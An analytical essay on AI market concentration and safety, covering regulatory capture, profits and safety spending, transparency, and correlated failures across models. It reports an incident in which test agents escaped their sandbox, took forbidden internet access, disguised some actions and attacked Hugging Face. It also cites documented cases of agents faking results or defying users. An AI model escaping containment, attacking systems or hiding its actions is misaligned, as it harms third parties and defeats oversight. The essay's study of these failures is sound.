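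POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that the companies' spending on lobbying rose sharply in the third quarter of 2026, as the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation. The rise doesn't show whether the companies were lobbying for stronger or weaker rules. J.B. Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, suspects they wanted weaker ones. When he signed his state's law, he told reporters that many federal politicians were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", according to the Daily Herald.

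Lawmakers would find it hard to exclude AI companies from rule-making altogether. In *Debatable* (Chalfant, 2026), Vivek Chilukuri of the think tank CNAS argues that governments know too little about AI to write good rules without industry's help. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence, replies that governments should collect information from AI companies but not let them write the rules. More expertise inside government would make it easier to follow Hauser's advice.

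### Telling a safety motive from a commercial one

In September 2026 President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. But industries have called for regulation that helped them. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* describes how the largest US meatpackers supported federal inspection from 1891 because it reopened European markets to their products. They then persuaded Congress to make taxpayers pay for the inspectors, while smaller competitors had to meet the same federal requirements.

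AI developers may also want regulation because a shared limit on the speed of development would relieve the pressure to race. In the race models, even a company that cares only about profit could want such a limit. The limit would have to bind every close rival, which is also what a company trying to protect its position would want.

The details of a rule can help distinguish the two motives:

- **Small developers.** A company that wants relief from racing gains little by burdening start-ups that are far from the frontier. A company that wants to exclude them has a reason to oppose exemptions and favour slow approvals.
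- **Cheaper compliance.** A company worried about safety should welcome public money for newcomers' audits, provided the audits stay strict. That money would defeat the purpose of a rule meant to exclude newcomers.
- **Costs to the leader.** Support is more convincing for a rule that would hurt the company itself, such as a pause that lets followers catch up, or liability that grows with the harm a model does.
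- **Conduct without a law.** A company that already follows the rule voluntarily probably believes in it, or at least doesn't find it very expensive.

Anthropic does fairly well on this evidence. Its draft exempts small developers, it already gives outside evaluators access, and the 60-to-90-day pause that Amodei suggested could reduce any lead it has. But it also proposed limiting the government's power to block models, which counts against it. OpenAI's record is harder to interpret, because the company opposed SB 1047 and its chief executive rejected compulsory approval, but the company later came to support national regulation. After its own agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had a safety reason to change its mind, but also a political reason to look responsible.

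Internal documents would be stronger evidence than any of this. If a company's lobbyists had discussed which competitors a threshold would hurt, that would come close to the proof of intent that Carpenter and Moss require. Lau and colleagues describe many promises by Democrats in Congress to investigate technology companies, so some such documents may become public in 2027.

### Whether fewer firms make capture more likely

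The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups find it easier to act together, because each member receives a larger share of the benefit. Suppose a favourable rule is worth $300 million to an industry of equal-sized firms, and lobbying for it costs $50 million. With three firms, each gains $100 million, so any one of them would pay for all the lobbying. With ten firms, each gains only $30 million, so they need to share the cost and may fail to agree on who pays.

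Vipra and Korinek expect capture to grow as the market becomes more concentrated. Regulators also have fewer sources of technical advice when a few companies employ most of the experts. But capture can still occur when there are many firms. Stigler's examples included licensed occupations, in which thousands of small businesses lobby through associations and benefit from keeping newcomers out. Small AI companies can organise too. In 2024, more than 100 start-up founders signed a letter against SB 1047.

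Even when there are only a few frontier developers, they can disagree about regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has funded Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws, while Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that supports AI safety rules. Lawmakers therefore hear two competing accounts of what regulation would do. A single developer would have no rival developer to oppose its lobbying, and would receive the whole benefit of any rule it obtained.

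## Market power, profits and spending on safety

A developer with few competitors can usually charge more for its AI models. People who favour having few developers hope that some of this extra profit, which economists call rent, will pay for safety. This assumes that a profitable firm has both the money for safety work and a reason to spend it that way. A firm can have one without the other, since a rich monopolist may prefer to pay its shareholders and a struggling start-up may want better security than it can afford.

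### What a monopolist pays for quality

In 1975 the economist Michael Spence showed that a monopolist can supply either too little quality or too much. Eytan Sheshinski published similar results a year later. This happens when a company charges everyone the same price, because the price then depends on the customer closest to not buying.

Suppose a safety feature costs $5 per customer. Customers would pay $10 more for it on average, but the customer least keen on the product would pay only $2 more. The company can raise its price by just $2 without losing that customer, so it leaves the feature out, even though the feature is worth twice what it costs. If the $10 and $2 were swapped, the company would add the feature even though it cost more than it was worth.

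AI probably resembles the first case. A hospital that depends on an AI model values it highly and worries about its safety, while a casual user on the verge of cancelling may care little about safety. A company can reduce the problem by selling hospitals a safer version at a higher price, but only for kinds of safety that it can build into one version and not another.

### Harm beyond a firm's own value

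Customers, whether hospitals or casual users, don't pay for the safety of people who never bought the product. A firm considers harm to those people only if it expects to pay for that harm, and it can't pay more than the firm is worth. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it can't afford to cover the damage it causes.

Suppose a company worth $20 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. A precaution that costs $250 million a year would halve that chance. It would prevent an average of $500 million of damage a year, so society should want it. But an accident can cost the owners only $20 billion, so the precaution would save them an average of only $100 million a year, and they would reject it.

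A company worth $60 billion would take the precaution because it would avoid expected losses of $300 million a year. A merger could create a company that valuable, and rents could also raise a company's value. But if the accident would do $10 trillion of damage, the precaution would be worth $50 billion a year to society, and the larger company would still pay no more than $300 million a year for it.

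In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, part of the pressure to race comes from the hazard that developers share. A merger removes that part because the merged developer takes account of harm to its former rivals. But a lone developer could still ignore the public's losses.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes two other effects of their decisions that AI firms don't fully take into account. Safety research is expensive to start and also helps rivals, so each firm has too little reason to pay for it. An AI accident comparable to the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident would also damage the whole industry's reputation. A lone developer would have more reason to do the research and avoid such an accident, since no rivals would share the benefits or the damage.

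### The dispute over competition between banks

Economists have studied these incentives most closely in banking. Deposit insurance gives banks a reason to take risks, because the insurer pays the depositors if a bank fails. Keeley (1988), in *Deposit insurance, risk, and market power in banking*, argued that banks had been careful anyway because a bank that failed would lose its valuable charter and the rents that came with it.

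Suppose a bank can take a gamble with an even chance of earning $20 million or ruining the bank. If the bank's future rents are worth $5 million, the expected gain is $10 million and the expected loss is $2.5 million, so the bank takes the gamble. If its future rents are worth $50 million, the expected loss rises to $25 million and the bank refuses.

Keeley argued that American banks got into trouble in the early 1980s, after deposit insurance had worked well for most of 50 years, because growing competition had made their charters less valuable. In data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986, he found that those with more market power held more capital and paid less to borrow from uninsured depositors, which suggests that the depositors considered them safer.

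Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, judged the evidence that competition makes banks riskier "mixed" and showed that competition could instead make them safer. A bank with few competitors charges more interest on its loans. Its borrowers then keep less of the profit from a safe project, so they choose riskier projects and default more often.

David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo combined the two arguments in 2010. When more banks compete, interest rates fall and fewer borrowers default. But banks also earn less interest from the borrowers who repay, and they need that income to cover losses on other loans. Another competitor can make banks safer when there are few of them, because the fall in defaults can outweigh the lost income, but it makes them riskier when there are already many. In this model, the risk of failure can therefore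 be U-shaped, with the safest market somewhere between monopoly and intense competition.

Two other models complicate the argument. In *Loan Market Competition and Bank Risk-Taking*, banks respond to safer borrowers by switching to riskier lending, which more than offsets the gain in safety. In *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, competition lowers margins, which makes banks more afraid of failing, so they lend more carefully. They still fail more often because they have less profit to absorb losses.

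The data have not settled the dispute. In *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations* (2007), Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal studied about 2,500 American banks and about 2,600 banks in 134 less industrialised countries, and found that banks facing more competition were less likely to fail. In 2009, Allen Berger, Leora Klapper and Rima Turk-Ariss found that in 23 developed countries, banks with more market power had riskier loans but were safer overall, partly because they held more capital.

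Keeley's argument applies only partly to AI. A bank can protect its future profits by refusing to gamble, but a frontier developer's may depend on reaching the next level of capability before its rivals. Larger future profits therefore give the developer more reason to hurry as well as more reason to avoid a catastrophe. This means the argument fits a developer with a secure monopoly better than one of three evenly matched developers. The argument about borrowers is harder to apply, because higher AI prices would not obviously make customers more likely to cause a catastrophe.

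### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines provide more direct evidence on whether profits make a company safer. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after running costs) in the previous year. She used the previous year's margin so that the costs of an accident couldn't lower the profits it was compared with. She also accounted for differences such as flight length and the dangers of flying in Alaska.

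Rose estimated that airlines with profit margins 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate was fairly uncertain, but the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. That makes it less likely that the link exists only because good managers produce both high profits and good safety records.

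The effect seemed strongest among the smaller airlines in her sample, at two to three times the overall figure. For the largest airlines, higher profits had no clear effect on accidents. Rose suggested that large airlines might find it easier to borrow, or that safety inspectors might leave them less freedom to skimp on safety. The leading AI developers have little trouble raising money, which makes them more like the large airlines, but they face much weaker inspection.

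Rose measured airlines' profits, not the number of competitors. The US government stopped controlling airlines' fares and routes in 1978, which let more airlines compete. Rose found no increase in accident risk afterwards. So even if profits help pay for safety, more competition doesn't necessarily cause more accidents.

A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University, found a different pattern. According to the university, accidents were most likely when an airline was very close to its profit target. For every 10 percent that its results were above or below the target, the chance of an accident was 7 percent lower. Madsen thinks people take risks, perhaps without realising it, to reach a goal that is close. If AI companies behave in the same way, even a very profitable developer could become careless when it is about to meet a target.

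### American nuclear plants after their sale

In the late 1990s, many American states began to let electricity producers compete on price. Utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies, whose income then depended on market prices. Utilities kept the rest and charged prices that regulators set to cover their costs. Some policymakers feared that the independent companies would save money by neglecting safety.

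Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing how safety changed at reactors that utilities sold and at those they kept. If, for example, emergency shutdowns fell from 2 a year to 1 at the sold reactors and from 2 to 1.5 at the others, the sale would account for 0.5 of the fall at the sold reactors and a national trend for the rest.

Hausman (2014) found that safety improved after the nuclear reactors were sold, with fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and less radiation exposure for workers. The size of the improvement was uncertain because such events are rare. Other researchers had found that the sales raised plants' output by 10 percentage points of their maximum, so safety did not suffer even though the reactors ran more.

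Hausman's explanation is that an independent company loses profits when a safety problem shuts down its plant, while a utility that could pass its costs on to customers had less to lose. This explanation relies on a regulator that can close unsafe plants. She stressed that owners still have too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, because the law limits what they must pay for one. Her data covered minor events, so she had to assume that plants with fewer of those were also less likely to have a major accident.

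In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Lei and Tsai disputed the size of the improvement. After correcting what they considered errors in data and method, they found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). The cautious conclusion is that nobody has shown that competition made the plants less safe, and it may have made them somewhat safer.

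A regulator that could suspend an unsafe AI model might have a similar influence, because a developer loses revenue while its model is offline. It would lose more if customers could switch to a competitor and might not return. But the threat of suspension gives a developer a reason to avoid only the problems the regulator will notice, and the developer might face no such penalty for a dangerous model that it uses only internally.

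### What AI developers can afford

The three frontier developers have been financed differently. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, while OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on outside investors. By their own accounts, OpenAI arranged $40 billion in new funding at a $300 billion valuation in March 2025, and Anthropic raised $13 billion at a $183 billion valuation that September. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) describes AI companies as still exploring how to become profitable and points to circular financing, in which companies invest in one another and buy one another's products.

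A developer on this scale can afford a large safety staff even without making a profit. Employing 200 safety researchers at $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, about 1.5 percent of what Anthropic raised in September 2025. Computing power and time are harder to give up for safety, because the company could use both to build a better model. Investors who expect rapid growth may also object more to a late release than to a large research team.

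Outsiders know much less about safety spending than about fundraising. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to give a team working on controlling superintelligent AI 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. It dissolved the team less than a year later. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he left that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. This is one former employee's account, but it suggests that a promised budget is a poor predictor of what a safety team receives.

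Even if companies reported their safety spending honestly, the figures would be difficult to compare. Making a model follow instructions more reliably can both prevent accidents and attract customers, so one company may count that work as safety and another as product development.

Google DeepMind scored lowest of the three companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, even though its parent company makes the largest profits. This suggests that managers' priorities can matter more than a parent company's wealth. But three companies are too few to show that profits don't matter, and the index measures safety practices rather than spending.

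### When more resources make the race safer

Giving developers more money or computing power can also raise the danger. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources for each firm always make AGI arrive sooner. They lower the chance that AGI ends in doom if the number of firms is below a critical level, and raise it if the number is above. Below that level, a firm expects to benefit from reaching AGI, so it is plausibly more willing to spend part of any new money on safety to protect that benefit.

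A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in a market with few firms, because each would have less to spend on safety. UChicago Harris quotes Dziuda as suggesting that governments could limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, so they can pursue both safety and new capabilities. But three developers might already be too many for this to work. If new capabilities arrive faster, governments and outside researchers also have less time to prepare, even if each firm spends more on safety.

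### Whether customers would pay for safety

Customer demand could give developers a reason to invest in safety even if their profits aren't high. CNAS expects businesses and governments to be more cautious buyers than consumers, who find it harder to judge a model's risks and may not bear the harm it causes. If so, a developer that earns most of its money from banks and hospitals would have more reason to build reliable models than one that depends on consumers.

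Even cautious businesses pay for safety mainly to protect themselves. A hospital may pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes about drug doses, because those mistakes could lead to lawsuits. It gains almost nothing if the developer also prevents terrorists from using the model to design a weapon. Better security against theft falls in between, since it might protect the hospital's data as well as the model's weights.

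Governments are the main exception, because they can buy on behalf of the public. CNAS recommends that they use their purchases to reward safe and secure AI. It also recommends requiring developers to tell governments about certain severe risks from models they use internally, which customers cannot reject.

### Whether insurers could provide the motive

Insurance could make a developer pay for risks larger than its own value. Suppose the law required the $20 billion company in the earlier example to insure against the full $100 billion of damage. With a 1 percent chance of an accident each year, a fair premium would be $1 billion a year. The precaution would halve the premium, saving the company $500 million, twice what the precaution costs. The company would then take the precaution even without a merger or any rents.

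This works only if the insurer can tell whether the company has taken the precaution. Otherwise insurance makes matters worse, since a company with full cover has less reason to be careful. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, lists ways insurers have reduced accidents, including audits, safety codes and research. But he also cites cases where insurers charged too little to win customers, or helped clients avoid liability through superficial compliance or by hiding information.

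Trout concludes that insurers could make the AI industry safer, but probably won't unless governments intervene. He proposes requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer would cover them all, preferably a mutual, which its policyholders own. Without competitors, it would have less reason to set premiums too low. He would bar developers from using "pure captives", insurers that belong to the company they cover, because a developer that used one would be insuring itself.

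His plan suits an industry with few developers, though it doesn't require a merger. But an insurer with only three clients and no past catastrophes to study would find it hard to tell a 1 percent risk from a 3 percent one, so it would have to rely on inspections. It would also have limited money. If it could pay out at most $100 billion, it would charge the same for an accident that did $100 billion of damage as for an equally likely one that did $10 trillion, so its premiums would give developers no extra reason to prevent the larger one.

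## What outsiders can see when few firms hold the frontier

Insurers, customers and governments can act only on dangers they know about. Opacity is the extent to which outsiders can't find out what a developer is building, how dangerous its systems are and what has gone wrong. The public sees released models and whatever the developer publishes about them. Independent researchers can also experiment on those models, and a few get deeper access by contract. Governments may test models before release and receive confidential reports. A developer can therefore be fairly open with a government while telling the public almost nothing.

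The argument that concentration makes development more opaque has three premises:

- With fewer developers, fewer organisations publish research and safety reports.
- Fewer outsiders understand frontier systems well enough to notice a problem, because a merger turns a rival's experts into colleagues.
- Researchers depend more on each developer's permission, which it can withdraw.

Suppose each developer has an independent 30 percent chance of refusing a researcher's request for access. With three developers, the chance that all of them refuse is 2.7 percent, compared with 30 percent if there is only one. But the extra developers help only if the researcher is studying a problem that all their models share, because access to Google's models wouldn't reveal a fault found only in OpenAI's.

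People who favour having few developers reply that a government can more easily force three companies to disclose information than ten. They add that a crowded market encourages secrecy, since anything a company publishes about its methods may help its rivals. A lone developer would not have that reason for secrecy, though it might still withhold information because of lawsuits, regulators or thieves.

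### What companies tell the public

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured developers' openness since 2023. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), they scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed each of 100 pieces of information about their main model. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 the model itself, including its risks, and 36 how people use it and how the company handles misuse. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89 percent of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised the average score by about 10 points.

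The final average was 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The drop from 2024 is hard to interpret because the researchers made the test stricter and kept only nine of the 100 items unchanged. But other signs suggest that companies became less open. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing how much computing power it used for training.

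IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. These three frontier developers averaged 41, the same as the average for all companies in the index, so being at the frontier made no difference overall.

Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed at most three of the 34 items about what went into their models. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that companies treat their computing power as a competitive advantage. A merger might weaken the competitive reason for secrecy but not the legal one. IBM disclosed all 34 items even though it has competitors, so companies seem to have some choice about how much to disclose. However, IBM estimated that its model cost only $10 million to build, so it probably had fewer valuable secrets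 to protect than a frontier developer.

### Whether openness follows market position

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety index includes a grade for sharing information. The table compares the eight companies that appear in both indexes.

| Company | Transparency index, 2025 (out of 100) | Safety index, 2026 (4.0 is an A) | Grade for sharing information, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.66 | B+ |
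| Google | 41 | 2.01 | B− |
| OpenAI | 35 | 2.28 | B− |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0.47 | D− |
| Meta | 31 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0.87 | D |
| Mistral | 18 | 0.33 | D− |
| xAI | 14 | 0.65 | D |

The three frontier developers lead this group in both indexes. But IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which are well behind the frontier and sell mainly to other businesses, were the most open companies in the transparency index. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it. If so, a company's openness may depend more on its customers than on its market position.

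A company can also become less open while staying at the frontier. OpenAI was a frontier developer throughout 2023 to 2025, but it fell from second place to fifth among the six companies that appear in all three editions of the transparency index.

Both indexes measure openness, at least in part. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public information and can't verify what companies say, so a company with good but secret safety practices would get a low grade. It also sent the companies a survey, but only five of the nine answered. Neither index can show how openness would change if the number of frontier developers fell, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were all at the frontier in every edition.

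### Models that stay inside the company

Both indexes focus on companies' main released models. A developer may use a more capable model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Customers and independent researchers can't test such a model while it stays internal, and the developer may publish nothing about it.

An internal model can be dangerous before any outsider has examined it. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI was the only company to explain when outside tests took place relative to its own use of a model. It said that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

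Internal models may also run with fewer safeguards than public ones. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the model mainly responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face was for internal research only. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure how well its models could hack. Its later technical report concluded that the protections on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe.

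Governments can see somewhat more than the public. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send state officials regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law exempts those summaries from public-records requests, so independent researchers can't check them.

Competition probably reduces the gap between internal and released models, because a company that holds back its best model may lose customers. A lone developer would lack this incentive, and so might one with a long lead, even with ten competitors behind it. But releasing a dangerous model early also lets more people use it, so outsiders learn about its risks partly by being exposed to them. Outside evaluators can learn about an internal model without that exposure if the developer gives them access. Such access would also help developers keep an agreement to slow down,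 since hidden capabilities make cheating easier.

### How the Hugging Face breach became public

The attack on Hugging Face shows how much can happen inside a developer before outsiders hear of it. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym when they escaped their isolated environment. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
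| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken over a shared software service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
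| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked the activity to the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

The victim detected and disclosed the attack before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. OpenAI told the public within a day of making the connection. It described the earlier warnings only in August, and acknowledged that some of them could have prompted a faster response. If the agents had never attacked another company, OpenAI would have been under much less pressure to discuss those warnings.

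Secrecy towards outsiders was only part of the problem. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know how significant the agents' messages were. A law requiring companies to report what they know wouldn't have revealed a danger that OpenAI itself hadn't understood.

The breach supports having independent companies elsewhere in the AI industry, though it doesn't show that three developers are more secretive than ten would be. If OpenAI had owned Hugging Face, there would have been no outside victim to disclose the attack. In a statement that OpenAI (2026) published on 21 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety.

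### What outside investigators could examine

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms on which OpenAI invited two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee to study the agents' behaviour. The investigators planned two days at OpenAI's offices but returned twice, for a total of six days. They received about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

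This access improved the public account of the attack. In July, OpenAI said the agents broke into Hugging Face to obtain solutions to the test. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. It also found that about 7 percent of the records it examined contained actions the agents had disguised, although only on a small scale. An investigator who saw only OpenAI's summary could have missed both findings.

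But OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could study. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation of itself. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate.

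METR also said that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it considered whether treating them harshly might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. This influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, it said, though it stood by its conclusions. Concentration could make this problem worse, because the fewer developers there are, the more of the frontier an evaluator loses sight of when one withdraws access. With only one developer, it would lose sight of the whole frontier.

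A legal right of access would reduce this dependence without requiring more developers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* proposed the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have, and suggested requiring it by law if companies won't grant it voluntarily.

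### Protection for employees and researchers

Employees can reveal problems that their company hasn't disclosed, but they risk losing their jobs. SB 53 protects employees who handle serious safety risks from retaliation by developers if they report certain dangers or violations to state or federal authorities, or to managers who can act on them. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. The law doesn't give the same protection to employees who go to a journalist.

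The Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published their whistleblower policies. Even the best policies scored at or near zero on some later parts of the process, such as standards for investigating complaints. Reviewers thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had not always followed their policies. They criticised Meta most sharply, for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising the company.

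Contracts can also silence employees after they leave. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened departing employees with the loss of equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report.

Researchers risk more by speaking out when there are few developers, because they have fewer places to do similar work if they are dismissed. If there were only one developer, a dismissed researcher would have to leave frontier development altogether. But even rival companies may hesitate to hire a known whistleblower, so having more developers is a poor substitute for legal protection.

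Independent researchers who look for dangers by trying to make models misbehave risk losing their accounts, because companies' terms of service often allow them to be suspended for it. In 2024 Shayne Longpre, who also worked on the transparency index, and other researchers asked companies for a "safe harbor", a promise not to suspend or sue people who test models in good faith. Companies can't cut off researchers who have already downloaded an open-weight model, but those models trail the frontier by months.

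Testing a model thoroughly can also be expensive. METR used $400,000 worth of model access over a few weeks, far more than most university teams could afford. Wan and colleagues found that only five of the 13 companies disclosed giving outside researchers free credits to use their models.

### Whether rivals expose one another

Forethought's case for having several developers relies partly on rivals exposing malpractice, but there is little evidence yet that frontier developers expose each other without permission. The closest case is from 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's models, but both companies had agreed to the tests, which covered only public models. A victim, rather than a rival frontier developer, disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

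Companies expose flaws in their rivals' ordinary software. Since 2014 a Google team called Project Zero has searched for security flaws in other companies' products as well as Google's own. It generally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. In January 2015 it published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to fix it, despite Microsoft's request to wait.

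AI developers may be reluctant to expose a rival's faults. A serious accident at one company could bring stricter rules for all of them, and a rival that is exposed may retaliate by looking for faults in the first company. A few firms could also settle into keeping quiet about one another more easily than many could, for the same reasons that small cartels hold together better than large ones.

On the other hand, each rival gains more from a scandal when there are fewer rivals. Suppose exposing one developer's fault would drive away customers worth $1 billion a year, and the remaining developers would share them equally. With two developers, the only rival would gain $1 billion. With three, each rival would gain $500 million, and with ten, about $111 million. More developers mean more potential critics, but each has less reason to pay for an investigation that also benefits other rivals.

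Any rival would also need access to the system it wanted to investigate. Google could test Windows because anyone could buy a copy, but competitors can't buy a model that its developer uses only internally.

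## Shared failures and dependence on key people

A rival can catch a developer's mistake only if it hasn't made the same one. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when several systems fail together for the same reason. Because developers can share causes of failure, their number is a poor guide to how well they protect against each other's failures. A similar problem arises inside a company if one person can overrule everyone else, because all its safeguards then depend on that person's judgement.

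### What a shared cause does to a count

Suppose a dangerous request has to get past three safeguards, and each fails 10 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail in 1 in 1,000 cases. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all three, all three fail in about 1 in 93 cases.

Let *p* be the chance that one safeguard fails, *n* the number of safeguards and β the share of failures that come from the common cause. For two or more safeguards, the chance that all of them fail is about

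β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ

The chance that all the safeguards fail is the chance of the shared failure plus the chance that every safeguard fails separately. In the example, this is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 0.0107. Adding safeguards reduces only the second term.

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β is 0.1 | All fail, if β is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
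| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 19 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 20 |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |

The same formula applies to developers whenever one working developer is enough, such as when a hospital needs a backup AI service or one company's model checks another's work. A lone developer is a single point of failure. But if half of all failures are shared, six developers are only about twice as reliable as one, and adding the second developer provides nearly all of that gain.

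Developers that can fail from the same cause are poor backups for one another, but shared causes also lower the chance of catastrophe when a single failure is enough to cause one. For example, if three developers each have a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 27 percent when their failures are independent and 10 percent when they always fail together.

### Programs by people who never met

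Software engineers once hoped to make critical systems reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the versions' answers. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They asked students at two American universities to write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They gave the students the same specification and told them not to discuss the project. They accepted each of the 27 programs only after it had passed 200 random tests.

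Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests. Six programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results more than 99.9 percent of the time. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

People working separately made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the early analysis found that shared faults always affected programs from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding made their answers wrong in borderline cases.

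Knight and Leveson's experiment used one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. They concluded only that engineers who assume versions fail independently will overestimate how much extra versions help. Butler and Finelli add, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments can't establish independence for systems that must almost never fail. The same problem applies to AI catastrophes, because nobody can run enough tests to learn how often two developers' safeguards would fail together.

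### Language models with the same wrong answers

Language models from different companies also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and 349 models on about 12,000. When two of the 71 models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For the 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

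Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but accuracy had a larger effect. For the smaller group, the researchers estimate that sharing a company adds about 2 percentage points to the rate of agreement, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average adds about 13. So the best models, which frontier developers make, may be the most likely to share their remaining errors.

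In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Nogueira and colleagues applied Knight and Leveson's idea to AI by having twelve models write programs for 224 problems. The programs failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Letting five programs vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with five independent programs.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. The correlation between their errors was 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper suggests that the models are alike because their training data overlap, their developers use similar human feedback to refine them, and they have the same basic architecture. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reports that earlier research most often attributes less varied model output to refinement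 after the main training.

The forecasting result is weaker than it looks. Two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would make identical errors. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that whether models agree too much depends on the expected level of agreement and the choice of models and questions. If a question is hard for every model, shared errors need not mean that the models have a common origin.

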